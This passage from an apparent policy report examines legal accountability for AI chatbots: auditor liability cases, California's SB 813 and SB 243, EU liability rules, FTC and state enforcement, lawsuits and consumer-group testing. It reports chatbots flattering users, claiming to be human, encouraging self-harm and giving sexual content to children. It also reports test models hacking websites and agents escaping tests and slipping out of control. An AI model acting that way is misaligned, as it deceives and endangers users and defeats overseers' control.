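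Primus settled all the cases in February 2015, before any trial, according to Perishable News' *PrimusLabs Dismissed From Jensen Farms Litigation* (2015). No jury decided whether the audit was careless or caused the deaths. Causation could be especially hard to prove for an AI audit. Dechow's daughter alleged that the melons would never have reached shops if the farm had failed its audit. But a vendor can usually sell a chatbot that has failed a voluntary audit, so the employee would need evidence that, after a failed audit, the vendor would have fixed the chatbot or the employer would have refused to buy it.

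Marler also mentions that the victims had acquired Jensen Farms' legal rights. This can avoid the privity requirement, because the injured person brings the client's claim against the auditor. The employee might do the same if the chatbot vendor went bankrupt, though any limit on damages in the audit contract would probably still apply.

### Breast implants and the company that certified the factory

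The longest-running test of a certifier's liability concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. EU law required a certifier, called a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV announced its visits in advance and didn't inspect PIP's business records. After French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010, PIP became insolvent, and thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV.

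Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP breast implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV, the notified body that had audited PIP, for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

The European Court of Justice (2017) found that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to deal with it. The court also confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the end user, but this didn't automatically give patients a right to sue. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court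 left direct liability to national courts.

National courts reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because it saw no warning signs that TÜV should have acted on. In another patient's case in 2020, it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaks its duties. In France, the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, 11 years after the implants came off the market, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

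A patient or user most needs to sue the certifier when the manufacturer can't pay. Many AI vendors are young companies that could fail after a serious accident. But the EU court based its reasoning on a law that gave TÜV a public role. A firm that sells voluntary certification for a chatbot has no such role, so European users would have to rely on ordinary national law.

The EU also now requires notified bodies for medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A clear duty like this makes it easier for a patient to prove that an inspector neglected its work, and it may prevent some frauds without a lawsuit.

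### How an audit can help the company that a user sues

No user appears to have sued an AI auditor or certifier over harm from a chatbot, although people have sued chatbot makers, so it is uncertain how a court would apply these cases to AI. California's SB 813, the new law on voluntary AI audits, addresses audits as evidence when a user sues the AI company, but it doesn't settle whether users can sue auditors.

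According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm if the audit followed a standard identified under the law. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state has another year to publish its criteria for auditors, so the clause may have little effect at first.

Suppose the employee sues the vendor for negligence. The vendor shows the jury a favourable audit and argues that a careful company would get one. To rebut this, the employee's lawyer has to obtain the full report and perhaps pay an expert to explain that few of the test conversations involved a medical warning sign. Read literally, the clause makes the existence of an audit relevant, whatever the audit examined. A vendor might offer a security audit as evidence in a case about chest pain, though a judge should give it little weight.

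The clause could also help the employee. If the auditor had warned the vendor about dangerous medical advice, the report would be strong evidence that the vendor knew. But in the worst case for the employee, a careless audit helps the vendor's defence and the auditor owes the employee nothing.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given companies more protection.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit over harm |
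|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the first version of the bill as "near total immunity". Under that version, if a certified companion chatbot encouraged users to kill themselves, their families couldn't sue for negligence. The committee also warned that private certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of those certifiers.

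The presumption in the second version, set out in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was much weaker. It covered only developers, and a claimant could overcome it with evidence that the developer had been careless, which claimants in negligence cases normally have to provide anyway. The presumption might have mattered most early in a case, before the claimant had obtained the developer's internal documents.

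By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. Amendments that summer added the current clause, and they appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

Supporters of stronger legal protection argue that companies need a reason to volunteer for an audit. An audit costs money, and a bad finding can later help someone sue, so a cautious lawyer might advise a vendor not to look for problems. In 2025 the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, offered "certain legal protections" to certified developers. After the presumption was dropped from the bill, the trade association TechNet complained that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet had also opposed the more generous version, so its complaint doesn't show that protection would have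 won its support.

The argument is sound about the number of audits. Suppose a vendor expects to pay $1 million a year in claims, and an audit costs $200,000. With full immunity, the audit saves the vendor $800,000 after its fee even if it makes the chatbot no safer, so the vendor will look for the easiest one. If the audit only serves as useful evidence and reduces payouts by 5%, it saves $50,000 in claims. The vendor will then buy it only if it also prevents injuries or wins customers, and a good audit is worth more than an easy one for those purposes. California's compromise will probably produce fewer audits than immunity would have, but it gives vendors more reason to want good ones.

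The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that no special rule was needed because courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good safety standard. If so, the final clause changes little about what judges would have done.

### What changes in the EU in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not mention. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. They don't have to be the buyer, so the employee could claim even though the employer paid for the chatbot.

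The vendor would be liable as the manufacturer, and the frontier lab might be liable too if its model was a defective component. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone, so an employee whose conversations leaked would have to claim under another law.

The directive doesn't make auditors liable, so an employee who wanted to sue one would still need to rely on national law, as Schmitt did. But the directive could bring audit reports into court. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include those reports. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A favourable report from a voluntary audit wouldn't defeat the claim, because the vendor is liable for a defective chatbot even if it took care.

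Vendors may dispute whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court ruled that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot vendor could argue that its product also just provides information. The employee could reply that the new directive covers software and that giving advice is this software's main function.

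A vendor that has to compensate an employee might try to recover the money from the auditor that passed the chatbot. The auditor could then end up paying for users' injuries even though it owed users no duty. But audit contracts often cap the auditor's liability, sometimes at about the size of the fee, which would leave little to recover.

### Whether liability would drive auditors away

Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability also applies to AI audits. Suppose an auditor charges $80,000 to examine a chatbot with 500,000 users, and the auditor's mistake contributes to ten deaths. At $3 million each, the claims would total $30 million, or 375 times the fee. A small specialist couldn't survive that, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Large accountancy firms might stay in the market but avoid wellbeing chatbots, whose users have the most to gain from a good audit.

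Auditors might also respond defensively by examining less. Under the rule in the Primus cases, liability depends on what the auditor undertook to do, so an auditor could avoid most claims about medical advice by leaving it out of the audit's scope. A prominent statement that "we did not test medical advice" would be more useful to the employee than an unexplained badge, but the chatbot's medical advice would still be untested. Liability can make auditors more careful with the tests they agree to do, but a customer or a law has to require the right tests.

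Experience in other industries suggests that the more extreme fears about liability are exaggerated. TÜV Rheinland still certifies products after years of claims against it, and food companies still use outside auditors. But TÜV is a large company with many other sources of income, and EU law requires many device manufacturers to use a notified body. Most AI vendors can go without an audit if liability makes it too expensive.

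*Hanberry* offers a reasonable middle course, in which an auditor is liable for carelessness but not for every fault it misses. Lawmakers could also cap damages and require auditors to carry insurance. With a $5 million cap, the auditor in the example would still risk more than 60 times its fee, which is plenty of reason to test properly. In California, even the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations wrote to legislators that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence, though they were probably more concerned about their members' losses than users' injuries.

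Rules for commercial auditors could do harm if they also covered everyone who tests AI. Hearst owed Hanberry a duty because it had sold its endorsement. A university team that tests a public chatbot unasked and publishes the failures has sold nothing and provided no service to the vendor, so there is little reason to treat it like Hearst. METR's work inside AI labs is a harder case because, although METR takes no fee from them, the rule the court applied to Primus also covers free services.

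## What consumer protection law does for users of AI

An employee who can't sue the auditor of a wellbeing chatbot may have a better case against the vendor under consumer protection law. The regulator or the injured person decides when to start such a case, and can demand documents the company would rather keep private. Taxpayers fund the regulator, and a private claimant's lawyer often takes a share of any compensation the company pays. None of them depends on the company for future business, but most cases begin only after people have been hurt.

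### The American tests of deception and unfairness

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect what they do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

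The vendor's promise of confidential support is easy to challenge as deceptive if the employer's monthly summary nearly identifies an employee with suicidal thoughts. A reasonable employee would take "confidential" to mean that the boss can't find out, and would have told the chatbot much less without that promise. The vendor's contract with the employer may allow the summary, but neither the contract nor a sentence buried in the privacy policy would excuse the deception.

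Advertisers need reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC used this rule against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A final order in February 2025 made the company pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. A vendor would need a proper study before advertising that its chatbot was "as good as a counsellor". This rule is the closest that general American consumer law comes to requiring a test before release, and a vendor can avoid the rule by keeping its claims vague.

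Badges can also mislead users. In 2023 the FTC accused the online counselling company BetterHelp of sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The FTC also objected to a seal that implied BetterHelp complied with the US health privacy law, because no government agency or outside body had checked whether it did. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to refund customers. An AI vendor would take a similar risk if it wrote "independently certified safe" beside a badge that covers only data security.

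The law is less settled when the chatbot makes the false statement. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two US senators, wrote to the FTC about Mr. Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. He died after setting out to visit it. Even if a company never made such a claim in its advertising, the ban also covers practices, and a company that designs a companion to seem human can expect some users to believe it is.

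Unfairness fits better when a vendor has promised nothing about medicine and its chatbot gives bad medical advice. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Delayed treatment for a heart attack is clearly a substantial injury. The vendor might argue that the employee could have avoided it by following a notice to consult a doctor about symptoms. The FTC could answer that the notice is little use to someone the chatbot has just told to blame stress. Weighing the injury against the benefits should favour the FTC, since telling people with chest pain to get help costs almost nothing.

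A case about flattery would be much harder. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm ordinarily doesn't make a practice unfair. An employee who lost friends after months of flattery would probably also need to show medical or financial injury.

Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An employee who wants to sue over an AI model their employer pays for needs a state law, and some state laws exclude people who paid nothing. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, requires a private claimant to have lost money or property.

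### The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions. It also bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice. A practice usually breaks these rules only if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. The European Commission interprets "decision" broadly, so choosing to keep using a service can count as well as choosing to buy it.

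If a company can foresee that a practice will particularly affect people who are vulnerable because of their age or mental infirmity, the test becomes how the practice affects an average member of that group. This could matter for a chatbot that a vendor offers to people with low mood. The directive also lists practices that are always illegal, including displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Authorities can ask a company to prove its factual claims and treat them as false if it can't.

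Italy's competition authority has already applied these rules to a chatbot. In 2025 it investigated whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had given users clear enough warnings that its model could invent facts. It closed the case in early 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The case took less than a year, but it didn't change how often the model was wrong.

The directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, such as an employee seeking help with sleep. The vendor could still argue that it supplied the product to the employer. The table is based on the assumption that the employee counts as a consumer.

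| What the vendor does | US deception | US unfairness | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises confidentiality, then sends the employer revealing summaries | Strong case | Possible | Strong case |
| Advertises "clinically proven" support without a study | Strong case | Possible if users are hurt | Strong case |
| Makes no medical claims, but its chatbot plays down chest pain | Weak | Possible | Uncertain |
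| Lets the chatbot flatter users so that they return | Weak, unless it advertised frank advice | Weak without medical or financial injury | Possible if it exploits vulnerable users |

### The FTC's study and its subpoenas

For a study of companion chatbots, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they do with the contents of conversations. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a research power that does not require a specific law enforcement purpose.

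FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that such studies usually take about five years. He expected to publish this one in 2027 and wanted to understand the market before bringing cases. His caution is reasonable because a badly chosen case could set a precedent that makes later ones harder, but people continue to use the chatbots in the meantime. Ferguson also expected the companies' answers to show what consumers expect of chatbots, though a consumer survey would show this more directly.

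The FTC has mostly pursued false claims about AI products. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. A 2025 settlement requires the company to have evidence for such claims. Finding the true figure required a test that customers could hardly have run themselves.

In December 2025 the FTC reversed itself and set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool people could use to write fake reviews, saying the complaint had unduly burdened innovation. In July 2026 it sought comments on a policy about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

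By October the FTC had become more aggressive, sending OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency also planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The immediate cause was that unreleased models had hacked websites during testing, so the investigation may reveal little about medical advice or flattery.

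Curi also reported that other AI organisations would receive demands later. If those organisations include the labs' outside evaluators, the FTC could read evidence that the labs removed from published reports.

### The attorneys general's letter on flattery and delusion

State attorneys general have moved faster. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about child safety (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). A more detailed letter followed on December 9, signed by attorneys general from both parties (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

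The Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, warning that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state laws. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the model presents itself as human. They linked sycophantic and delusional outputs to several deaths and to hospitalizations for psychosis. They also classed these outputs as dark patterns, which are designs that undermine people's ability to choose for themselves.

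The letter asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026, including allowing "independent third-party audits reviewable by state and federal regulators". It didn't specify who should choose or pay the auditors, how often audits should happen, or what result would count as a failure. A company could hire its usual firm and still meet the request. Regulators could at least read the report, which might discourage the kind of copying that Deepdelver alleged in Delve's audits.

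Other requests would do more for users:

- Academics and civil society groups could test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.
- Companies would tell users directly if a model had given them potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional answers.
- They would separate decisions about safety from efforts to increase revenue.
- They would publish the results of safety tests before releasing a model.

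The request to notify users is the most unusual. Audit reports normally go to the vendor, but an employee who was notified might see a doctor in time. Notifying users would be hard, because the company would have to recognise the bad answers among millions of conversations.

The letter was a request backed by the threat of lawsuits, and no company committed to audits in the first public replies. OpenAI was reviewing the letter and said it "shares their concerns", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment.

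### From letters to lawsuits

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. That month a coalition of attorneys general also asked OpenAI for documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits against the company under their consumer protection laws.

Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves. Arizona says it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and works with outside experts who review the model's behaviour. It added that teenagers spend on average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

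That average doesn't rebut the complaint, because if 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day with the chatbot, they would raise the average by only three minutes. The states still have to prove their accusations, but they can ask for the full distribution of usage times and for whatever the outside experts told the company.

Companies can resist requests for information. California sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped from its tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California can ask a judge to order the company to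 answer, while an outside evaluator could only report that the company had resisted.

### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The wellbeing chatbot probably qualifies. The law protects users whether or not they paid, which solves one of the employee's problems under older consumer laws.

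A company that operates such a chatbot has these main duties:

- It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the procedure.
- If it knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.
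- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to crisis services.

A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. Users needn't wait for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. The fixed sum matters because many real injuries are hard to value in dollars. A vendor that failed to give 2,000 users a required notice would owe at least $2 million if each could show some injury.

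Earlier drafts also required regular third-party audits of compliance, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Under the final law, a company writes its own procedure for suicidal users, and nobody has to test it. The company would presumably have chosen and paid the auditor, but an auditor might still have found out whether the procedure worked.

The yearly reports won't fill this gap. Suppose one chatbot refers 900 users to crisis services and another refers 100. The second may have fewer users in crisis, or it may be missing most of them. To tell which, the state would need to know how many users needed help, but the law doesn't require companies to count those they missed. The law also has no rule about chest pain, so the employee would need to rely on other laws.

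### Audits in proposals to protect children

According to MLex, more than 35 states had introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots by June 2026, and at least seven had laws on how chatbots treat minors. A California ballot proposal has attracted more interest in auditing than most of these measures. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, created it in January 2026 by merging their rival proposals, and it called for independent audits of risks to children.

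The sponsors' outline left companies to choose and pay their own auditors. OpenAI would have been one of the audited companies, so it was helping to write the terms of its own audit. The involvement of Common Sense Media, a children's group, was some protection against weak criteria. But agreeing on good criteria at the start doesn't prevent a company from changing auditors after a bad result.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills and warned that conflicting requirements could burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose favours parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. A common audit standard could reduce the burden, since one set of tests might meet many states' requirements, but any mistake in the criteria would affect all of those states.

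### What families' lawsuits have produced

Private lawsuits can reveal how a chatbot behaved, which company audits rarely do, and they give the injured person some chance of compensation. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by June 2026.

The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case and several others. The terms were private, and the public never saw the evidence that a trial would have produced.

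In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides chose figures that help them, but those figures still give more detail about a harmful series of conversations than any SOC 2 report would.

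The companies changed their products after these suits. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations that November. Other pressures, including the FTC's study, came at about the same time, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

Compensation depends on whether the company can pay. Character Technologies is now bankrupt, and bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered $10 million for assets that include the app and users' chat histories. The sale would depend on transferring the conversations without asking users again.

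In October, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for users in any bankruptcy sale of Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. The states had begun investigating after a 2024 lawsuit and identified potential violations, but nearly two years later the limits were still voluntary.

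Proving that a chatbot caused an injury may be the hardest part of a private case. A civil court asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 10% of people with a certain heart problem die if doctors treat it promptly, and 15% die if a chatbot delays their care. The chance that the delay caused a particular death is

(15% − 10%) ÷ 15% = 33%

If a chatbot were responsible for 50 of every 150 deaths, the chance that it caused any particular death would be about 33%. Because that is below 50%, each family could lose its lawsuit. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, which could help. A regulator has an easier task because it can show that a practice is likely to cause injury without identifying which 50 people died from it.

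### TRUSTe and the yearly reviews that didn't happen

Deception law also applies to companies that sell certification seals. TRUSTe, an American company, certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal for a fee. It said on its website that it reviewed every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

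The FTC didn't need to show that a website had harmed a visitor, because TRUSTe's false statement about its reviews was enough. The same argument would apply to an AI certifier that advertised quarterly tests and didn't run them. But the argument depends on what the certifier promised, so one that promises only to read a vendor's documents, and does so, hasn't deceived anyone, however little the documents show about the product. The FTC also brought the case about eight years after TRUSTe first missed reviews.

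The economist Benjamin Edelman had already tested whether the seal was a good guide to which sites to trust. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

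Edelman's explanation was that untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal and could get one easily. In Stahl and Strausz's model, by contrast, bad sellers don't buy certificates because they know they would fail. The comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices and didn't promise that a site was free of unwanted software, though many visitors probably didn't make that distinction. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in Edelman's data.

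TRUSTe sometimes acted against the companies it certified. In 2000 a bankrupt toy retailer, Toysmart, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. TRUSTe, which had certified Toysmart, alerted the FTC, and the FTC sued to stop the sale. A chatbot certifier could protect users' conversations in the same way if it were willing to report a client.

### Why enforcement reaches so few cases

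In the largest recent success, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, which resolved claims by nearly every state. Many of those states had sued in October 2023, so a user who was 13 then was about 16 when the company settled. A chatbot maker could replace its model several times in that period, and investigators would then be arguing about a version that nobody can use any more.

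Regulators' budgets limit how many cases they can bring. The FTC has roughly $400 million a year for everything from mergers to telephone scams, and Meta's settlement alone was about 45 times that. States can share the work, as they did against Meta, and a few large penalties may influence companies that no regulator has time to investigate. Smaller vendors have less reason to worry, because regulators are unlikely to pursue the vendor of, say, a wellbeing chatbot with 20,000 users unless something terrible happens.

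Regulators also depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the US Congress's watchdog agency, GAO. A teenager who found poor advice comforting has no reason to complain.

Changes of government add uncertainty for vendors. In 2024 the FTC was bringing cases over AI tools that other people might misuse. By the end of 2025 it had withdrawn the order in one of those cases, and ten months later it was demanding documents from the leading labs. State attorneys general and private lawyers provide some continuity, because a new FTC chairman can't cancel their cases.

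None of these authorities routinely tests chatbots before people use them. An enforcer can demand a vendor's test results, but if the vendor never tested how its chatbot answers questions about chest pain, it will have no results on that to hand over.

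## Testing carried out on behalf of users

Consumer groups, academics and journalists can test an AI product without waiting for the vendor to ask. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four talking toys for $494 in total and tried to get them to misbehave. A $99 teddy bear called Kumma told the researchers that they might find knives in a kitchen drawer or a knife block. Its maker, FoloToy, hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't keep the answers out of the report.

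### What outsiders can find out

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the product | What a customer actually gets, including faulty hardware | Which model runs it and where the data go |
| Posing as a user | Whether protections for that kind of user work | How real users of that kind behave |
| Scripted conversations | How products differ when asked the same things | Problems outside the script, or that take months to develop |
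| Donated chat logs | What a chatbot told real people over a long period | How common the problem is among all users |

Testing a finished toy can expose faults that no test of the underlying model would find. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while its Minor Mode was on, although the company says that mode prevents this. But PIRG couldn't always tell which model a toy used. For one toy in the 2025 tests, the best clue was a privacy policy that listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's data.

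Adult researchers, not children, carried out PIRG's tests. They set two of the toys for a five-year-old and asked about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, first at the start of a conversation and then in chats of ten minutes to an hour. They conceded that a child would be unlikely to bring up "kink", the word that prompted Kumma to give explicit details. The result shows that Kumma's safeguards could fail, but not how often they would fail with a real child.

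Products are easier to compare when testers ask them all the same questions. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? did this with 40 questions and six AI tools, using a clean browser and resetting the computer to the same state between runs. This kept earlier searches from influencing the answers. It also removed the personal history that a regular user builds up, so the test could not have detected a chatbot becoming more flattering after three months of nightly conversations.

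Donated logs can fill that gap. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Scripted tests could not reproduce conversations of that length. But people who believe they were harmed are the most likely to donate, so the logs can't show what share of users have the same experience. The logs may also contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

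The wellbeing chatbot would be harder to test than a teddy bear because the vendor sells it only to employers. A consumer group would need an employee willing to lend a login or donate conversations, and unafraid of the employer finding out.

### PIRG's toys and the companies that could withdraw them

PIRG set out to test four toys in 2025, but one couldn't hold an internet connection. In short conversations, the other three mostly avoided questions about sex and drugs or referred the researcher to an adult. In longer ones, one of the toys, Kumma, described sexual practices and brought up others that the researcher hadn't mentioned. The Miko 3 robot had a different fault, replying that it "would feel very sad" when a researcher asked how it would feel if they left.

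According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear. OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitored its services for policy violations. Whatever that monitoring found, OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after someone outside the company had bought the bear and talked to it.

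PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and some had improved. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Miko 3 protested less often when researchers ended a chat, and that its chatbot could be switched off entirely. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first test, and without a second test parents would have had only that promise to rely on.

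On November 23, 2026, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that it required sellers to follow the law. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by December 2 the company was removing most of these toys, including dozens that PIRG and NBC News had identified in their own tests. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that Walmart and Macy's have also stopped selling new ones.

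PIRG's tests were not the only pressure on Amazon. California had already passed a four-year moratorium on some of these toys, starting in January 2027, and New York's governor signed a five-year one the day after the letter, so Amazon would soon have had to stop selling many of the toys in both states anyway. The tests gave campaigners and legislators specific failures to cite, but nobody can say how much difference they made on their own.

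Amazon also removed Miko's toys, although Miko says PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. If a good result doesn't keep a product on sale, companies have less reason to work for one. A defender of Amazon's decision could answer that neither better safeguards nor PIRG's tests settle whether a young child should have an artificial friend at all.

### Which? and advice about money

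In the September 2025 test, experts from Which? reviewed 228 answers about money, law, health and consumer rights. They marked each for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and whether it gave proper warnings. Perplexity came first with 71% and Meta AI last with 55%. Some questions contained deliberate mistakes. In one example from Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, a user wants to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance" when the allowance for this tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

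In a newer 2026 test, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions about personal finance. Gemini scored highest at 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity shared last place with 60%. ChatGPT described a savings product that didn't exist. Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a paid link to a firm that offers fast cash but may pay less than the market price. Most of the standards used in audits that vendors pay for don't mention this kind of steering towards a sponsor.

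Perplexity's fall from first to joint last doesn't show that it got worse, because the two tests used different questions and somewhat different marking. Google objected that 15 queries weren't a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the ranking, since a few unlucky answers could account for much of an eight-point gap. The objection is weaker against particular errors, because a chatbot's average score doesn't help a saver who goes looking for an invented account.

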